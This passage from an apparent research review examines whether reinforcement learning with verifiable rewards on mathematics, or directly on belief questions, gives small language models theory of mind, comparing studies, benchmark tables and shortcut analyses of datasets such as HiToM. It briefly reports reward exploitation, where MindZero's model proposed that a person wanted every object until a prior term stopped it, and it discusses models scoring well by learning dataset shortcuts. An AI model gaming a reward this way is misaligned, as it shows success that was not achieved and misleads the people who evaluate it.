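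The models' word choices differed more clearly. Huan and colleagues had each trained model write an answer, then checked how highly the base model would have ranked each token at that point. The average difference in rank was 0.98 for reinforcement learning and 10.6 for SFT without thinking. One prompt asked for an email telling the user's boss that the user was quitting, with a title in double angle brackets. The reinforcement learning model's reply contained 14 tokens with a changed rank, including the brackets and "formally". An SFT model's reply contained 158, many of them words like "Wait" and "Hmm" that belong to a chain of thought. Longer replies have more chances to differ, so the averages are a fairer comparison than the counts.

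These results are consistent with de Haan and colleagues' view that RLVR mainly makes existing abilities more reliable. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly reports that in arithmetic, RLVR changed the probabilities of the model's outputs but not its internal representations of reasoning errors. If this view is right, a base model's understanding of other minds should survive mathematical training, but there is no particular reason to expect it to improve.

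The protection may not come from the reward either. The abstract of the version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, identifies on-policy training as the key to transfer. In on-policy training, a model learns from text it has written itself, which according to the paper helps in both reinforcement learning and supervised learning. The SFT models in the table had imitated another model's text. They had also trained with a learning rate 50 times higher, which could account for some of the extra change, although learning rates aren't directly comparable between the two methods.

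### Before and after, in 18 models

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) were less optimistic about transfer in *Breaking Barriers*. They compared 18 open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning. Their 16 benchmarks covered mathematics, code, and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which includes medicine, law and finance. On average, the models gained 2.87 percentage points in the domains they had trained on and lost 3.19 points elsewhere.

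Individual results varied widely around those averages. Outside their training domains, three models lost more than 20 points each, one gained 24, and the median change was a loss of about 2.5 points. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in the domains they had trained on, so they had no gain to transfer. The set also includes models trained on finance, chat and instruction following. The models trained on mathematics, code or both lost an average of 0.27 points in the knowledge domain, which is practically no change.

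Hu and colleagues then trained three copies of one model themselves, using 40,000 problems in mathematics, code or the knowledge domain. The starting model had 1.5 billion parameters and had already learned to reason by imitating R1. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.13 points in mathematics and lost 1.81 points across the other two domains combined. It improved at code but got worse at knowledge questions. The copy trained on code also got worse at knowledge questions.

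Their explanation is that transfer depends on the pattern of reasoning. Mathematics and code follow fixed logical steps, while a legal or medical question often requires interpreting ambiguous or incomplete information. If so, mathematical training should help more with the Sally-Anne story than with judging Mary's purchase of the moldy chips.

One of Hu and colleagues' own checks weakens their general conclusion. When they repeated the mathematical training on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the model gained 6.47 points in mathematics and 1.41 points elsewhere, and both gains were statistically significant. They count this as another failure to generalise because the gap between the two gains was about the same as before, but the model still improved slightly outside mathematics.

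Some of the knowledge scores are also questionable. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the starting point for one of the finance models, scored 3.26% on PubMedQA. The possible answers are yes, no and maybe, so guessing should score far higher. As with ACPBench and HaluEval, the score probably depends heavily on whether the model put its answer in the expected form.

### Why the two studies disagree

Huan et al. and Hu et al. agree that reinforcement learning on mathematics improves programming. Their results in medicine are also closer than their conclusions suggest, since Huan et al.'s model gained only 2.6 points on HeadQA.

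Much of the remaining disagreement probably comes from differences in the starting models. Huan and colleagues started with a base model, which could improve on almost any test by learning to answer properly and to think before answering. Hu and colleagues avoided models that had only been pretrained, and the one they trained could already write long chains of thought. Their models had less to gain from these general effects of training, so any improvement would have had to come mostly from the mathematics itself.

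Huan and colleagues' claim that reinforcement learning transfers well also rests partly on a comparison with supervised fine-tuning, which did badly. Hu and colleagues compared each model only with its own earlier version. A model that barely changes outside mathematics therefore looks good next to a fine-tuned model but disappointing next to its earlier version.

SFT is not always harmful, though. In *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested LIMO, a model trained to imitate just 817 long solutions to mathematics problems. It scored 10.2% higher than its starting model on GPQA and 11.8% higher on LogiQA, a test of logic. Huan and colleagues also tested LIMO and found indices of 16.8 for other reasoning and −6.7 for non-reasoning. Zhou and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning on mathematics improved several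 kinds of general reasoning.

### Chat and writing

Bhaskar and colleagues provide the evidence closest to audience modelling, because they tested models on open-ended requests, which have no single right answer. The models trained on mathematics scored on average 10 to 25 points lower on chat and creative writing than models trained with the researchers' own method.

That method keeps the long chain of thought but changes what earns the reward. Bhaskar and colleagues took about 7,500 prompts from real conversations and had the model think before replying. A second model, trained on human preferences, then scored the reply. For each model trained this way, they trained another with the same kind of reward but no thinking. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, after a first stage of SFT on answers by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash:

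| Benchmark | Before any of this training | Preference reward, no thinking | Preference reward, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench (chat) | −7.0 | 42.0 | 50.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 32.1 | 45.6 | 58.7 |
| ArenaHard V2 (chat) | 5.1 | 19.9 | 22.9 |
| Creative Writing V3 | 55.0 | 83.6 | 84.3 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 23.8 | 21.1 | 22.1 |

Thinking before replying made models clearly better at chat once the reward depended on the quality of the reply. Long chains of thought therefore don't make a model bad at conversation. The benefit for creative writing was small here, and a model trained from the Llama base did slightly worse with thinking than without it (80.9 against 84.2).

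The comparison with mathematical training is much less controlled. Only one of the mathematics models, Qwen2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo, was trained directly with reinforcement learning. The others were trained by SFT from a stronger model, and Huan and colleagues found that such models tend to lose non-reasoning abilities. The gap of 10 to 25 points may therefore be largely due to SFT, and the preference-trained models also had the advantage of training on chat.

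Even the high scores don't show that a model has a sense of its audience, because none of these benchmarks tests whether the model's replies change depending on what the reader knows.

### Which of the tests are social

None of Huan and colleagues' twelve benchmarks tests theory of mind. CoQA comes closest in form, because a model has to follow a conversation to know whom "she" refers to, but it can do that without tracking what anyone believes. HeadQA includes questions about psychology, but only as an academic subject. IFEval checks, for example, whether a resignation email has its title in brackets, but not how the boss would react to the email.

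Hu and colleagues' 16 benchmarks include no social test either. Zhou and colleagues used BBH, a collection of tasks, some of them on sarcasm and on whether a person acted intentionally. But they report it as a single score, which also covers tasks such as sorting words. Some attention to the person asking helps on Bhaskar and colleagues' chat and writing benchmarks, but these don't measure it separately.

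In *NeuReasoner*, Javadov, Aitkazinov and colleagues (2026) tried to get the benefits of reasoning training from prompts alone. In their system, a model answers a question in steps and chooses instructions for each one, including a "theory-of-mind lens" that directs its attention to other people's beliefs and perspectives. They tested the system on mathematics, code and seven psychological tasks on topics such as risk-taking, exploration and learning from rewards. None of the seven measures social reasoning, so the paper is less relevant here than the lens makes it sound.

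The study shows why results from mathematics may be a poor guide to other abilities. With large enough models, the prompts matched or beat thinking mode on arithmetic, code and one task about probabilities, but thinking mode stayed ahead on tasks that involved taking risks or choosing under uncertainty. Whether prompts can draw out an ability without further training evidently depends on the ability, and nobody has yet found out whether they can do so for theory of mind.

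### One before-and-after result on a social test

The closest thing to the experiment this question needs is a comparison that Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT*, made while studying whether games are useful for training. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct by reinforcement learning on mathematics alone and tested them on SocialIQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, such as why someone did something or how they would feel afterwards. Other copies trained on a single game:

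| Training | SocialIQA, 1.5B model | SocialIQA, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.64 | 75.44 |
| Mathematics | 65.92 | 75.90 |
| Matrix games | 64.12 | 76.20 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 64.12 | 76.41 |
| Who's the Spy | 60.70 | 74.92 |

The small model gained 38 points on SocialIQA, but training on tic-tac-toe improved its score by nearly as much. The model had started below chance, which is one in three because each question has three options. The most likely explanation is that any of this training taught it to give its answer in the right form.

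The 7B model already answered properly, and training it on mathematics made almost no difference. It gained 0.46 points, or about nine more correct answers out of 1,954, which is well within sampling error. In Who's the Spy, where players describe a secret word and vote on who was given a different one, its success rate fell from 25% to 18%. With only 100 rounds in each test, that drop could also be chance.

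This is weak evidence against transfer. The training raised the 7B model's score on MATH500 by only 3.8 points, so there was little mathematical improvement to carry over. SocialIQA is also mostly a test of social common sense, and a model can do well on it without ever working out what a person falsely believes. (Lyu and colleagues give 42.00 as this model's average on four general benchmarks after mathematical training. The four scores they list average 52.5, slightly below the 53.4 it started with.)

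### The missing experiment

No published study appears to train a model by RLVR on mathematics or code alone and measure its theory of mind before and after, though some come close. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) compares pretrained models with their finished versions on theory of mind, but the later training covered many things. *GlyphBench* (2026) trains separate models on 100 mathematics problems and 100 programming problems, then tests them on a collection of reasoning problems.

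Other researchers have tested the opposite direction, whether social training improves mathematics. *MARO* (2026) reports that training on simulated social interaction typically raised scores in mathematics and instruction following by 2.5 to 3.3 points. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) found that rewarding correct answers about beliefs did not change a model's performance on school-level mathematics. Even if social training does help with mathematics, training on mathematics may not help with social tasks.

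The missing experiment would start with several copies of one base model and train each differently:

- One copy would have RLVR on mathematics, and another would have RLVR on code.
- A control copy would see the same mathematics problems but earn its reward for putting an answer in the required form, right or wrong. If it improved as much on social tests as the mathematics copy, better reasoning would not be the explanation.
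- Another copy would learn by SFT from its own correct solutions. This would show whether reinforcement learning adds anything beyond practice on text the model wrote itself.

The tests could draw on the set used in *Social-R1* (2026), which includes ToMBench, SimpleToM and Hi-ToM. The models should write their own answers where possible, with enough room to finish their reasoning, and the stories should contain both true and false beliefs. Questions about out-of-date photographs would help identify the cause of any gain. If scores rose equally on photographs and false beliefs, the model would probably have become better at tracking changes in general. In a separate test, the model would explain the same thing to a beginner and a specialist, without being told to adapt the explanation.

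The experiment would also need a lot of questions. With 1,000 independent questions and scores around 70%, the margin of error on the difference between two models is about four points, which is larger than many of the effects that Hu and colleagues report. Repeating each training run would show how much the results vary by chance.

A simpler version would need no new training, because Huan and colleagues have released the models from their controlled experiment. Researchers could give Qwen3-14B-Base a few worked examples so that it answers properly, then test it and the mathematics-trained copy on the same theory-of-mind questions.

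## Rewarding small models for correct answers about beliefs

A program can check the answer to a false-belief question as easily as the answer to a sum, so researchers can use RLVR to train models directly on questions about beliefs instead of mathematics. Several groups did this with small open models in 2025 and 2026, and the models' scores rose by tens of points on the tests they had trained for. The groups disagree about whether the models learned to reason about other minds or only how the test stories are structured.

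### High scores from very short answers

In April 2025, Lu, Zhang and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning "unlocks" theory of mind in small models. A month later they gave the paper a more doubtful title, *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*

They trained five versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 3,200 questions. HiToM supplied 2,000 of them, with at most three nested beliefs. The other 1,200 came from ExploreToM, whose designers used a search program to assemble stories that are difficult for language models. In one story, Brody moves a typewriter into a cardboard box in the back room of a thrift store while Lucas secretly watches. Evelyn and Lucas then come in, and Evelyn moves the typewriter to a plastic storage bin. The question is where Evelyn will search for the typewriter.

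The training used GRPO with groups of 16 answers. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 2, with one more point at stake for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right markers. For comparison, Lu and colleagues trained other copies by SFT on the bare answers, with no reasoning to imitate. These are the percentages of correct answers before training, after RLVR and after SFT:

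| Model | HiToM, all orders | New fourth-order questions | ToMi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 30.3 / 70.8 / 81.0 | 23.8 / 85.8 / 88.2 | 29.4 / 54.3 / 77.8 |
| 1.5B | 40.7 / 79.2 / 80.5 | 25.2 / 89.3 / 86.2 | 54.1 / 75.9 / 76.3 |
| 3B | 39.2 / 81.2 / 87.0 | 27.5 / 88.2 / 92.7 | 47.8 / 80.2 / 79.6 |
| 7B | 52.2 / 83.3 / 87.3 | 28.8 / 82.8 / 94.0 | 54.7 / 74.0 / 80.9 |
| 7B, long-context version | 40.7 / 84.5 / 86.5 | 17.8 / 94.5 / 93.7 | 54.9 / 81.1 / 81.1 |

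The long-context model scored 84.5% on HiToM, well above GPT-4o's 69.0%. It also improved on ToMi, even though the training included no ToMi questions. But ToMi is an older set of script-generated stories in much the same style ("Amelia moved the jeans to the treasure_chest. Hunter exited the hall."), so it doesn't test the model on very different material.

The smallest model's results are harder to believe. After RLVR, the 0.5B model got 85.8% of fourth-order questions right, more than the ordinary 7B model. It also did better on these questions than on HiToM as a whole, even though HiToM includes the easier orders.

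The 1.5B model's responses became 88.4% shorter as its HiToM score nearly doubled. The two smallest models' chains of thought often just repeated the answer or copied the structure of the prompt. Lu and colleagues call this "reasoning collapse" and found it in the models with 3 billion parameters or fewer. The 7B models' responses stayed about the same length, and the long-context 7B model usually tracked who had seen what.

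Lu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the reasoning for logic and for accuracy about the story, on a scale from 0 to 1. The long-context model's rating rose from 0.515 to 0.717. The 3B model's rose too, from 0.423 to 0.598, so shorter reasoning was not always worse. DeepSeek-V3 had the best rating, 0.826, but answered only 58.7% of the fourth-order questions correctly. Even in the larger trained model, then, the accuracy of its answers had improved more than its explanations had.

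They also gave the chains of thought to GPT-4o-mini and asked it the same questions. Its score rose from 30.5% to 91.8% with the long-context model's reasoning, or to 77.3% when they removed the concluding sentence. The 3B model's reasoning raised it to 76.2%, or to 55.8% without the conclusion. The rest of the reasoning evidently helped too, although removing the last sentence does not remove every earlier mention of the right container.

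### What the comparison with SFT implies

SFT matched or beat RLVR on most of these tests, even when Lu and colleagues cut the training data to 800 questions. The SFT models never practised writing out their reasoning. Lu and colleagues conclude that models may be able to pass these benchmarks without simulating anyone's mental states step by step.

That conclusion needs some care, because a model can keep track of things without writing them down. Sahin and colleagues found components inside a Qwen2.5 model that detect when a belief no longer matches the world, and SFT could have strengthened something similar. But the 0.5B model's score makes a simpler explanation likely, and so does the drop in accuracy when the stories are retold. ExploreToM's stories come both as bare lists of events and as natural narratives. After RLVR, the long-context model scored 92.3% on the lists and 77.2% on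 the narratives, a drop of 15 points, while GPT-4o dropped only 5.

RLVR on beliefs left the models' performance on school-level mathematics intact, but SFT reduced it almost to zero, probably because it had taught the models to answer immediately instead of working through the problem. Huan and colleagues found a similar difference after training on mathematics, where the SFT models lost other abilities and the RLVR model kept them.

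### Training on one test and trying another

Lu and colleagues' fourth-order and ToMi questions closely resembled their training data. Sarangi and Salam tested models on less similar questions in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, posted in July 2025. They trained seven copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one for every combination of HiToM, ExploreToM and FANToM, the dataset of conversations that people leave and rejoin. Each dataset supplied 900 training questions. The main held-out test was OpenToM, for which a language model wrote ordinary narratives about characters with preferences and intentions.

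On the tests they had trained for, the models improved by an average of 35 percentage points on HiToM, 22 on ExploreToM and 65 on FANToM. On OpenToM, the seven models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model when prompted for a chain of thought. With 600 questions, each score has a margin of error of about four points, so a small improvement could have gone undetected, but not one as large as those on the tests they had trained for.

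The new skill often failed to carry over even to other questions about the same conversations. The model trained only on FANToM got 91.5% of FANToM's two-option questions right. But when it had to list everyone who knew a fact or could answer a question, it scored 40.9%, slightly below the untrained model's 43.0%.

The 65-point gain on FANToM also started from an unusually low score. The untrained model got 27% of the two-option questions right, when guessing would get about 50%. FANToM's wrong answers deliberately echo the wording of the conversation, and the model apparently chose them for that reason. Reversing all its answers would have given it 73%, so much of the improvement may come from learning to avoid the option that sounds like the conversation. That does not help with questions that ask for a list.

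Training sometimes made a model worse at other tests. After one model was trained on ExploreToM alone, its score fell from 27% to 14.5% on FANToM and from 44.4% to 37.1% on HiToM.

### Why the hardest questions became the easiest

The most revealing result is on HiToM. Sarangi and Salam left fourth-order questions out of the main training set, yet those questions improved most, by up to 59 points. They then trained separate copies on different orders of belief. These are the percentages of correct answers:

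| Trained on | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.8 | 48.3 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
| 1st only | 75.0 | 56.7 | 38.3 | 27.5 |
| 2nd only | 41.7 | 67.5 | 76.7 | 70.8 |
| 3rd only | 43.3 | 59.2 | 70.0 | 72.5 |
| 4th only | 35.0 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 85.8 |
| 1st to 3rd | 73.3 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 94.2 |

A model that worked through the beliefs one at a time would be expected to make more mistakes on longer chains. The untrained model roughly does, but the model trained on the first three orders does better on longer chains. The model trained only on the fourth order is even harder to explain as a good reasoner. Its score on the simplest questions fell by 31 points, yet someone who can work out what Ann thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks should also be able to work out what Ann thinks.

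Sarangi and Salam infer that the models exploited some pattern in the stories that is more reliable at higher orders, but they do not identify it. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) identify one such pattern in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*. They report that a rule based on where the object was when the first person named in the question left the room correctly answers 95% of HiToM questions, and 99% of the third- and fourth-order ones.

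Lu and colleagues reprint an example story from HiToM. Olivia, Chloe, Oliver, Lily and Avery are in a playroom with a tangerine. Olivia moves it to a blue pantry and leaves. Chloe leaves next, then Oliver. Lily moves the tangerine to a red bottle and leaves, and Avery moves it to a blue crate and leaves. The others return later and move it several more times, but Chloe never comes back. The question is where Oliver thinks Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks the tangerine is.

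The careful solution starts with Chloe. She last saw the tangerine in the blue pantry, with Lily and Avery still in the room, so as far as she knows they think it is there. Oliver saw her leave and knows all this, so the answer is the blue pantry. The shortcut is to find "Oliver" in the question, find the line where he leaves, and name the container that held the tangerine at that point. This also gives the blue pantry, and nobody's beliefs come into it. (Oliver leaves three times in all. The last time, he has just put the tangerine in a red drawer, so the rule has to use one of his earlier exits.)

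An even cruder rule works here, which is to name the container that held the tangerine when the first person left. Olivia, whom the question doesn't mention, left first, and she had just put the tangerine in the blue pantry.

A rule like this would work better at higher orders because a question that names more people is more likely to include the first person who left. Suppose that five people leave one at a time, and that a question names some of them at random. A chain of beliefs can include only what everyone in the chain saw, so the answer is where the object was when the first of the named people left. The chance that this person was also the first of all five to leave is 20% for a first-order question, which names one person, 40% for a second-order question, 60% for a third-order one and 80% for a fourth-order one. The crude rule would be right at least that often, and sometimes more,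 because people often leave without moving anything.

The model trained only on fourth-order questions scored 35.0%, 52.5%, 73.3% and 85.8%, a little above each of those figures. Real HiToM stories have several rounds and sometimes include lies, so the match doesn't prove that the model had learned this rule. But the rule explains the scores much better than the idea that the model had become good at nested beliefs. It is also consistent with You and colleagues' finding that very few of HiToM's fourth-order questions depend on a separate event for each belief.

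### From a statement to a question

The peer-reviewed version appeared a year later, in July 2026, in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Its title is now a question, *Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?*, and Sarangi and Salam (2026) still mostly answer no. In the abstract, they now acknowledge that scores on untrained tests sometimes rose, but these gains came at unpredictable points in training and did not extend to other untrained tests. They also say there that the models' behaviour is "likely" narrow overfitting, and they no longer describe the models as "hacking" the training data.

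Results in other papers may depend on which version of a model the researchers tested. If a model's score on a test it wasn't trained on rises and falls during training, a researcher who picks the version that scored best on that test will report transfer, and one who picks a different version may find none. In the preprint, Sarangi and Salam avoided this problem by choosing the version of each model that did best on held-back questions from its own training sets.

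### Checking the stories first

Zhong and colleagues, who presented their paper at ICML in 2026, first trained a model on FANToM and HiToM. They became suspicious when it did better on third- and fourth-order questions than on first- and second-order ones, so they checked eight datasets for shortcuts. They showed a language model a sample of questions and answers, asked it to suggest simple rules, turned each rule into a program and ran it on other questions. A dataset failed if any rule beat guessing by at least 20 points, or if features such as an answer's length or the words it shared with the story were too closely related to whether the answer was right.

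HiToM, ExploreToM, FANToM and ToMi failed. In ExploreToM, when a question asks about a room and the story mentions or emphasises only one, that room is the correct answer 98% of the time. When a question asks about a container, the last one mentioned is correct 72% of the time. This rule works for the story of Brody's typewriter, where it gives the plastic storage bin, the place Evelyn will search. Together, the two rules score 87%. In ToMi, the answer to any question containing "really" or "now" is the object's final container. The four datasets that failed include every one that Sarangi and Salam trained on and both that Lu and colleagues used.

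The four datasets that passed were OpenToM, ToMATO, MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM. The last two include video. Many questions across the four require more than tracking an object. In one OpenToM story, Matthew loves bananas and wants them within easy reach, and Grant moves a banana away from him. The model has to say whether Matthew's attitude is positive, neutral or negative.

Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, or its version for images, separately on each dataset and tested it on held-out questions. The training sets for OpenToM and ToMATO had about 2,800 and 2,500 questions. SFT again used bare answers. These are average scores over three runs:

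| Test | Untrained | SFT | RLVR without thinking | RLVR with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM | 46.4 | 83.1 | 78.7 | 89.1 |
| ToMATO | 67.5 | 87.9 | 87.1 | 90.0 |
| MMToM-QA | 45.0 | 74.3 | not given | 83.3 |
| MuMA-ToM | 43.3 | 75.2 | not given | 81.1 |

On OpenToM's first-order questions, SFT and RLVR with thinking tied at 95.0%. RLVR's advantage came from second-order questions (87.7% against 77.3%) and questions about attitudes (76% against 65%).

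The advantage was usually larger when the test differed from the training data. For the altered stories, GPT-5 changed a crucial detail, such as "like" to "dislike", so that the right answer changed too:

| Test | Untrained | SFT | RLVR with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM second order, after training on first order only | 45.7 | 65.3 | 74.3 |
| ToMATO second order, after training on first order only | 62.2 | 81.7 | 84.8 |
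| MMToM-QA in five new settings, such as a medieval castle | 47.8 | 67.0 | 80.9 |
| OpenToM, altered stories | 46.0 | 66.0 | 81.2 |
| ToMATO, altered stories | 68.0 | 73.8 | 85.3 |

The altered stories are the best evidence that the training taught more than surface patterns. A model that had learned which answers go with which stories should do badly when changing one word reverses the answer. The SFT model lost 17 points on OpenToM, and the RLVR model lost 8.

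Zhong and colleagues conclude that RLVR must include explicit reasoning to work well on theory of mind. Without thinking, RLVR left the model's score on attitude questions at 36%, where it had started. SFT reached 65% without thinking, so written reasoning can't be essential for those questions. RLVR more likely failed because a model answering in one word gives almost the same answer every time, while thinking first makes the answers vary. If all eight answers in a group are "neutral", they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing.

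### Whether this overturns the negative result

The choice of training data explains most of the difference between the two studies' results. When Zhong and colleagues trained the same 7B model on ExploreToM, it scored between 94% and 96% on that test with all three methods, but its HiToM score fell from 43.6% to about 35%, much as Sarangi and Salam had found. A model trained on stories with an easy shortcut apparently learns the shortcut, which then hurts its performance on other tests. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rated the logic of the RLVR model's reasoning at 1.0 out of 10 after this training, down from 4.5 before it.

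The high OpenToM scores don't contradict Sarangi and Salam, because Zhong and colleagues' model had trained on OpenToM. The comparable results are its scores on other tests after that training. On ToMATO, RLVR raised the score from 67.5% to 70.4%, whereas SFT lowered it to 56.8%. On ExploreToM, RLVR raised it from 62.0% to 71.0%, and SFT raised it to 63.5%. So cleaner training data did produce some transfer between tests. But the gain on ToMATO was 2.9 points, compared with 22.5 when the model trained on ToMATO itself, and ExploreToM is one of the datasets that failed the shortcut check.

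RLVR's advantage over SFT is also less certain than it looks. Zhong and colleagues used a learning rate 20 times higher for RLVR than for SFT. The SFT model did learn, reaching 99% on some of OpenToM's location questions, but better tuning might have closed part of the gap. The researchers also didn't test SFT on worked examples, because a stronger model or paid annotators would have had to write them. That comparison would show whether RLVR's benefit comes from the reward or from having reasoning to learn from.

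A newer study found almost no gap between RLVR and SFT. Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on HiToM, ToMi, OpenToM and BigToM, a set of stories about what people see, believe and do. They used the same learning rate for both methods. Averaged over all the models and tests, RLVR with free reasoning scored 67.0%, and SFT on answers alone scored 66.7%.

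Two of those tests had failed the shortcut check, but the result on OpenToM was mixed as well. RLVR scored higher than SFT with the 7B model (85.9% against 82.5%), lower with the 3B model (78.8% against 81.5%), and almost the same with the 14B model. Oh and colleagues used only OpenToM's simpler location questions, and their models' free reasoning averaged just 52 tokens. Longer reasoning on harder questions might have helped more.

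### One rule instead of a long chain of thought

Oh and colleagues got a clearer improvement by changing what the model writes before it answers. In one of their stories, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer's latte, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk while she is busy. Before predicting what Noor will do, the model writes an if-then rule, for example that if Noor thinks the pitcher still contains oat milk, she will make the latte with it. The reward depends on the answer and on whether the rule has the right form, but not on whether the rule is true.

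This raised the average from 67.0% to 74.2% and halved the length of the reasoning. Telling the free-reasoning models to be brief helped much less, so brevity was not the main cause. On HiToM, the 7B model scored 44.4% with ordinary free reasoning, 46.1% with short reasoning and 60.0% with a rule. Training models to imitate rules and answers through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) averaged 61.4%, worse than SFT on answers alone.

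The rule seems designed to fix the fault that Gu and colleagues found with SimpleToM, where models correctly answer that Mary can't see the mold but don't use this to predict what she will do. However, Oh and colleagues did not test their models on SimpleToM. They tested each model on new questions from the datasets it had trained on, so the study shows how to learn those tests more efficiently but not whether the skill transfers.

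*Social-R1* trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on 700 difficult questions that experts had written to defeat shortcuts. With a reward only for format and correct answers, the 4B model's score on SimpleToM rose from 54% to 90% and the 8B model's from 62% to 94%, although neither had trained on that test. The 8B model improved on all eight tests in the study, by an average of 11 points.

SimpleToM accounted for nearly nine tenths of the 4B model's total improvement, and the model's scores fell on HiToM, on a test of everyday social knowledge and on one about white lies. SimpleToM is also unusually easy to improve on by accident, because a model that had learned to assume that characters don't know things would do well on it. The 8B model's gains are harder to dismiss this way because they were spread over more tests.

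Rewarding only the answer still encouraged the 8B model to keep referring to the multiple-choice options from the start of its reasoning, before it had worked out what was happening in the story. In one story, Grimmo, a robot who lives underground and has never seen the sky or a human, stretches out his arms and spins. The model concluded he was probably imitating a dancer, because the story compares his movements to a dancer's. The right answer was a glowing mushroom, the only option Grimmo could have seen. Adding rewards for the order, content and length of the reasoning raised the 8B model's overall score from 70.0% to 72.7%, but models judged the order and content, so that version is not strictly RLVR.

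### MindZero's reward without labelled beliefs

All of these methods need someone to write down the correct answer, which is easy for an invented story. But nobody can label what a real person in a kitchen is thinking at each moment. In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for labels by rewarding a model for explaining the person's actions.

The model watches a sequence of actions and proposes several hypotheses about the person's goal or beliefs, with a probability for each. A separate planning program or language model then estimates how likely the actions would be if each hypothesis were true. The reward is:

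$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i\big[\log P(a\mid m_i,s)+\log P(m_i)\big]-\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i\log q_i$$

Here a is the person's actions, s the situations in which they acted, m_i a hypothesis, and q_i the probability the model gives it. P(m_i) is how plausible the hypothesis was in advance. The last term is the entropy, which is larger when the model spreads its probability over several hypotheses.

Suppose that a woman takes a second plate from a cupboard. She may be setting the table for one or for two, and both were equally plausible beforehand. If the chance of her taking a second plate is 0.1 when she is setting it for one and 0.6 when she is setting it for two, the rewards for different answers are:

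| Probability given to "for one" | Probability given to "for two" | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | −1.41 |
| 0 | 1 | −1.20 |
| 1/7 | 6/7 | −1.05 |

The best answer is also the one that Bayes' rule gives, since 0.6 is six times 0.1. The model therefore gets the most reward when it is as confident as the evidence justifies, and its answer can be scored without finding out how many people are coming to dinner.

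Zhang and colleagues used the trained model to guide a helper in a simulated household. The helper made tasks 2.3% faster with an untrained Qwen3-4B and 19.1% faster with the trained one. Training without the entropy term reduced the speedup to 5.2%, because the model settled on one goal too early. The term for prior plausibility had less effect on speed, but it stopped the model from exploiting the reward by proposing that the person wanted every object in the house. In a small study where 12 people controlled the main character, the speedup was 19.7% with the trained model and 2.6% with the untrained one.

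This is closer to real social interaction than a multiple-choice question, because the helper acts on what the model infers. But the model still has to be told to guess the person's goal at every step, and a separate planner decides how to help, so this doesn't test whether a model thinks about other people unprompted. The method also doesn't yet cover beliefs about beliefs. In the household setting, a language model estimated how likely the actions were and how plausible the goals were, so the reward could only be as accurate as that model's estimates of how people behave.

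### Implications for mathematics and code

Rewarding a model for correct answers about beliefs should improve its theory of mind more than rewarding it for correct answers in mathematics, because the reward depends at least partly on beliefs. If training on OpenToM adds only 2.9 points on ToMATO, training on competition problems would probably not add much more.

Transfer from mathematics is still possible, though. Models trained on HiToM did badly elsewhere partly because they could learn something easier than theory of mind from its stories. Mathematics problems can't teach a model where an object was when a character left the room. If a model trained only on mathematics improved at false-belief questions, it would have to be using something more general, such as better tracking of what changed and when. The failures of direct training are therefore weaker evidence against transfer from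 mathematics than they seem.

They do show what to look for in such an experiment. A rise in the overall HiToM score would mean little without the scores for each order, since a model can get better at the fourth order while getting worse at the first. The experiment should also include altered stories and tests from several sources, and the researchers should decide in advance when to stop training.

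The *Social-R1* result is more direct evidence of how much general reasoning training helps with social reasoning. Qwen3-8B could already write long chains of thought and solve difficult mathematics problems when it scored 62% on SimpleToM. After training on 700 questions about people, it scored 94%. Even if some of that gain came from learning to assume ignorance, the model's earlier reasoning training had left much room for improvement.

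## Games, negotiation and persuasion with a live partner

Nearly all the tests so far ask a model about people in a story. In a game, a negotiation or an argument, the model deals with someone directly, and usually nobody asks it what the other party believes. These tests therefore come closer to showing whether models use theory of mind unprompted. But a model can also win with a good general strategy that ignores whom it is facing.

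### Decrypto

*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) turns a board game into a test of whether models can write hints that one player understands and another does not. Two teammates, Alice and Bob, share four numbered keywords that their opponent, Eve, can't see. In each round, Alice draws a secret code of three different digits from 1 to 4 and gives a hint for each digit's keyword, in order. Bob and Eve both see the hints and guess the code separately, and then everyone learns the answer. Alice and Bob lose if Bob guesses wrong twice or Eve guesses right twice, and they win if they last eight rounds.

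Suppose the keywords are (1) star, (2) jazz, (3) thunder and (4) plane. In one round, the code is 2-3-4 and Alice's hints are "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Eve now knows that "Zeus" goes with 3. If Alice later uses "lightning" for thunder, Eve can match it to "Zeus" without knowing the keyword.

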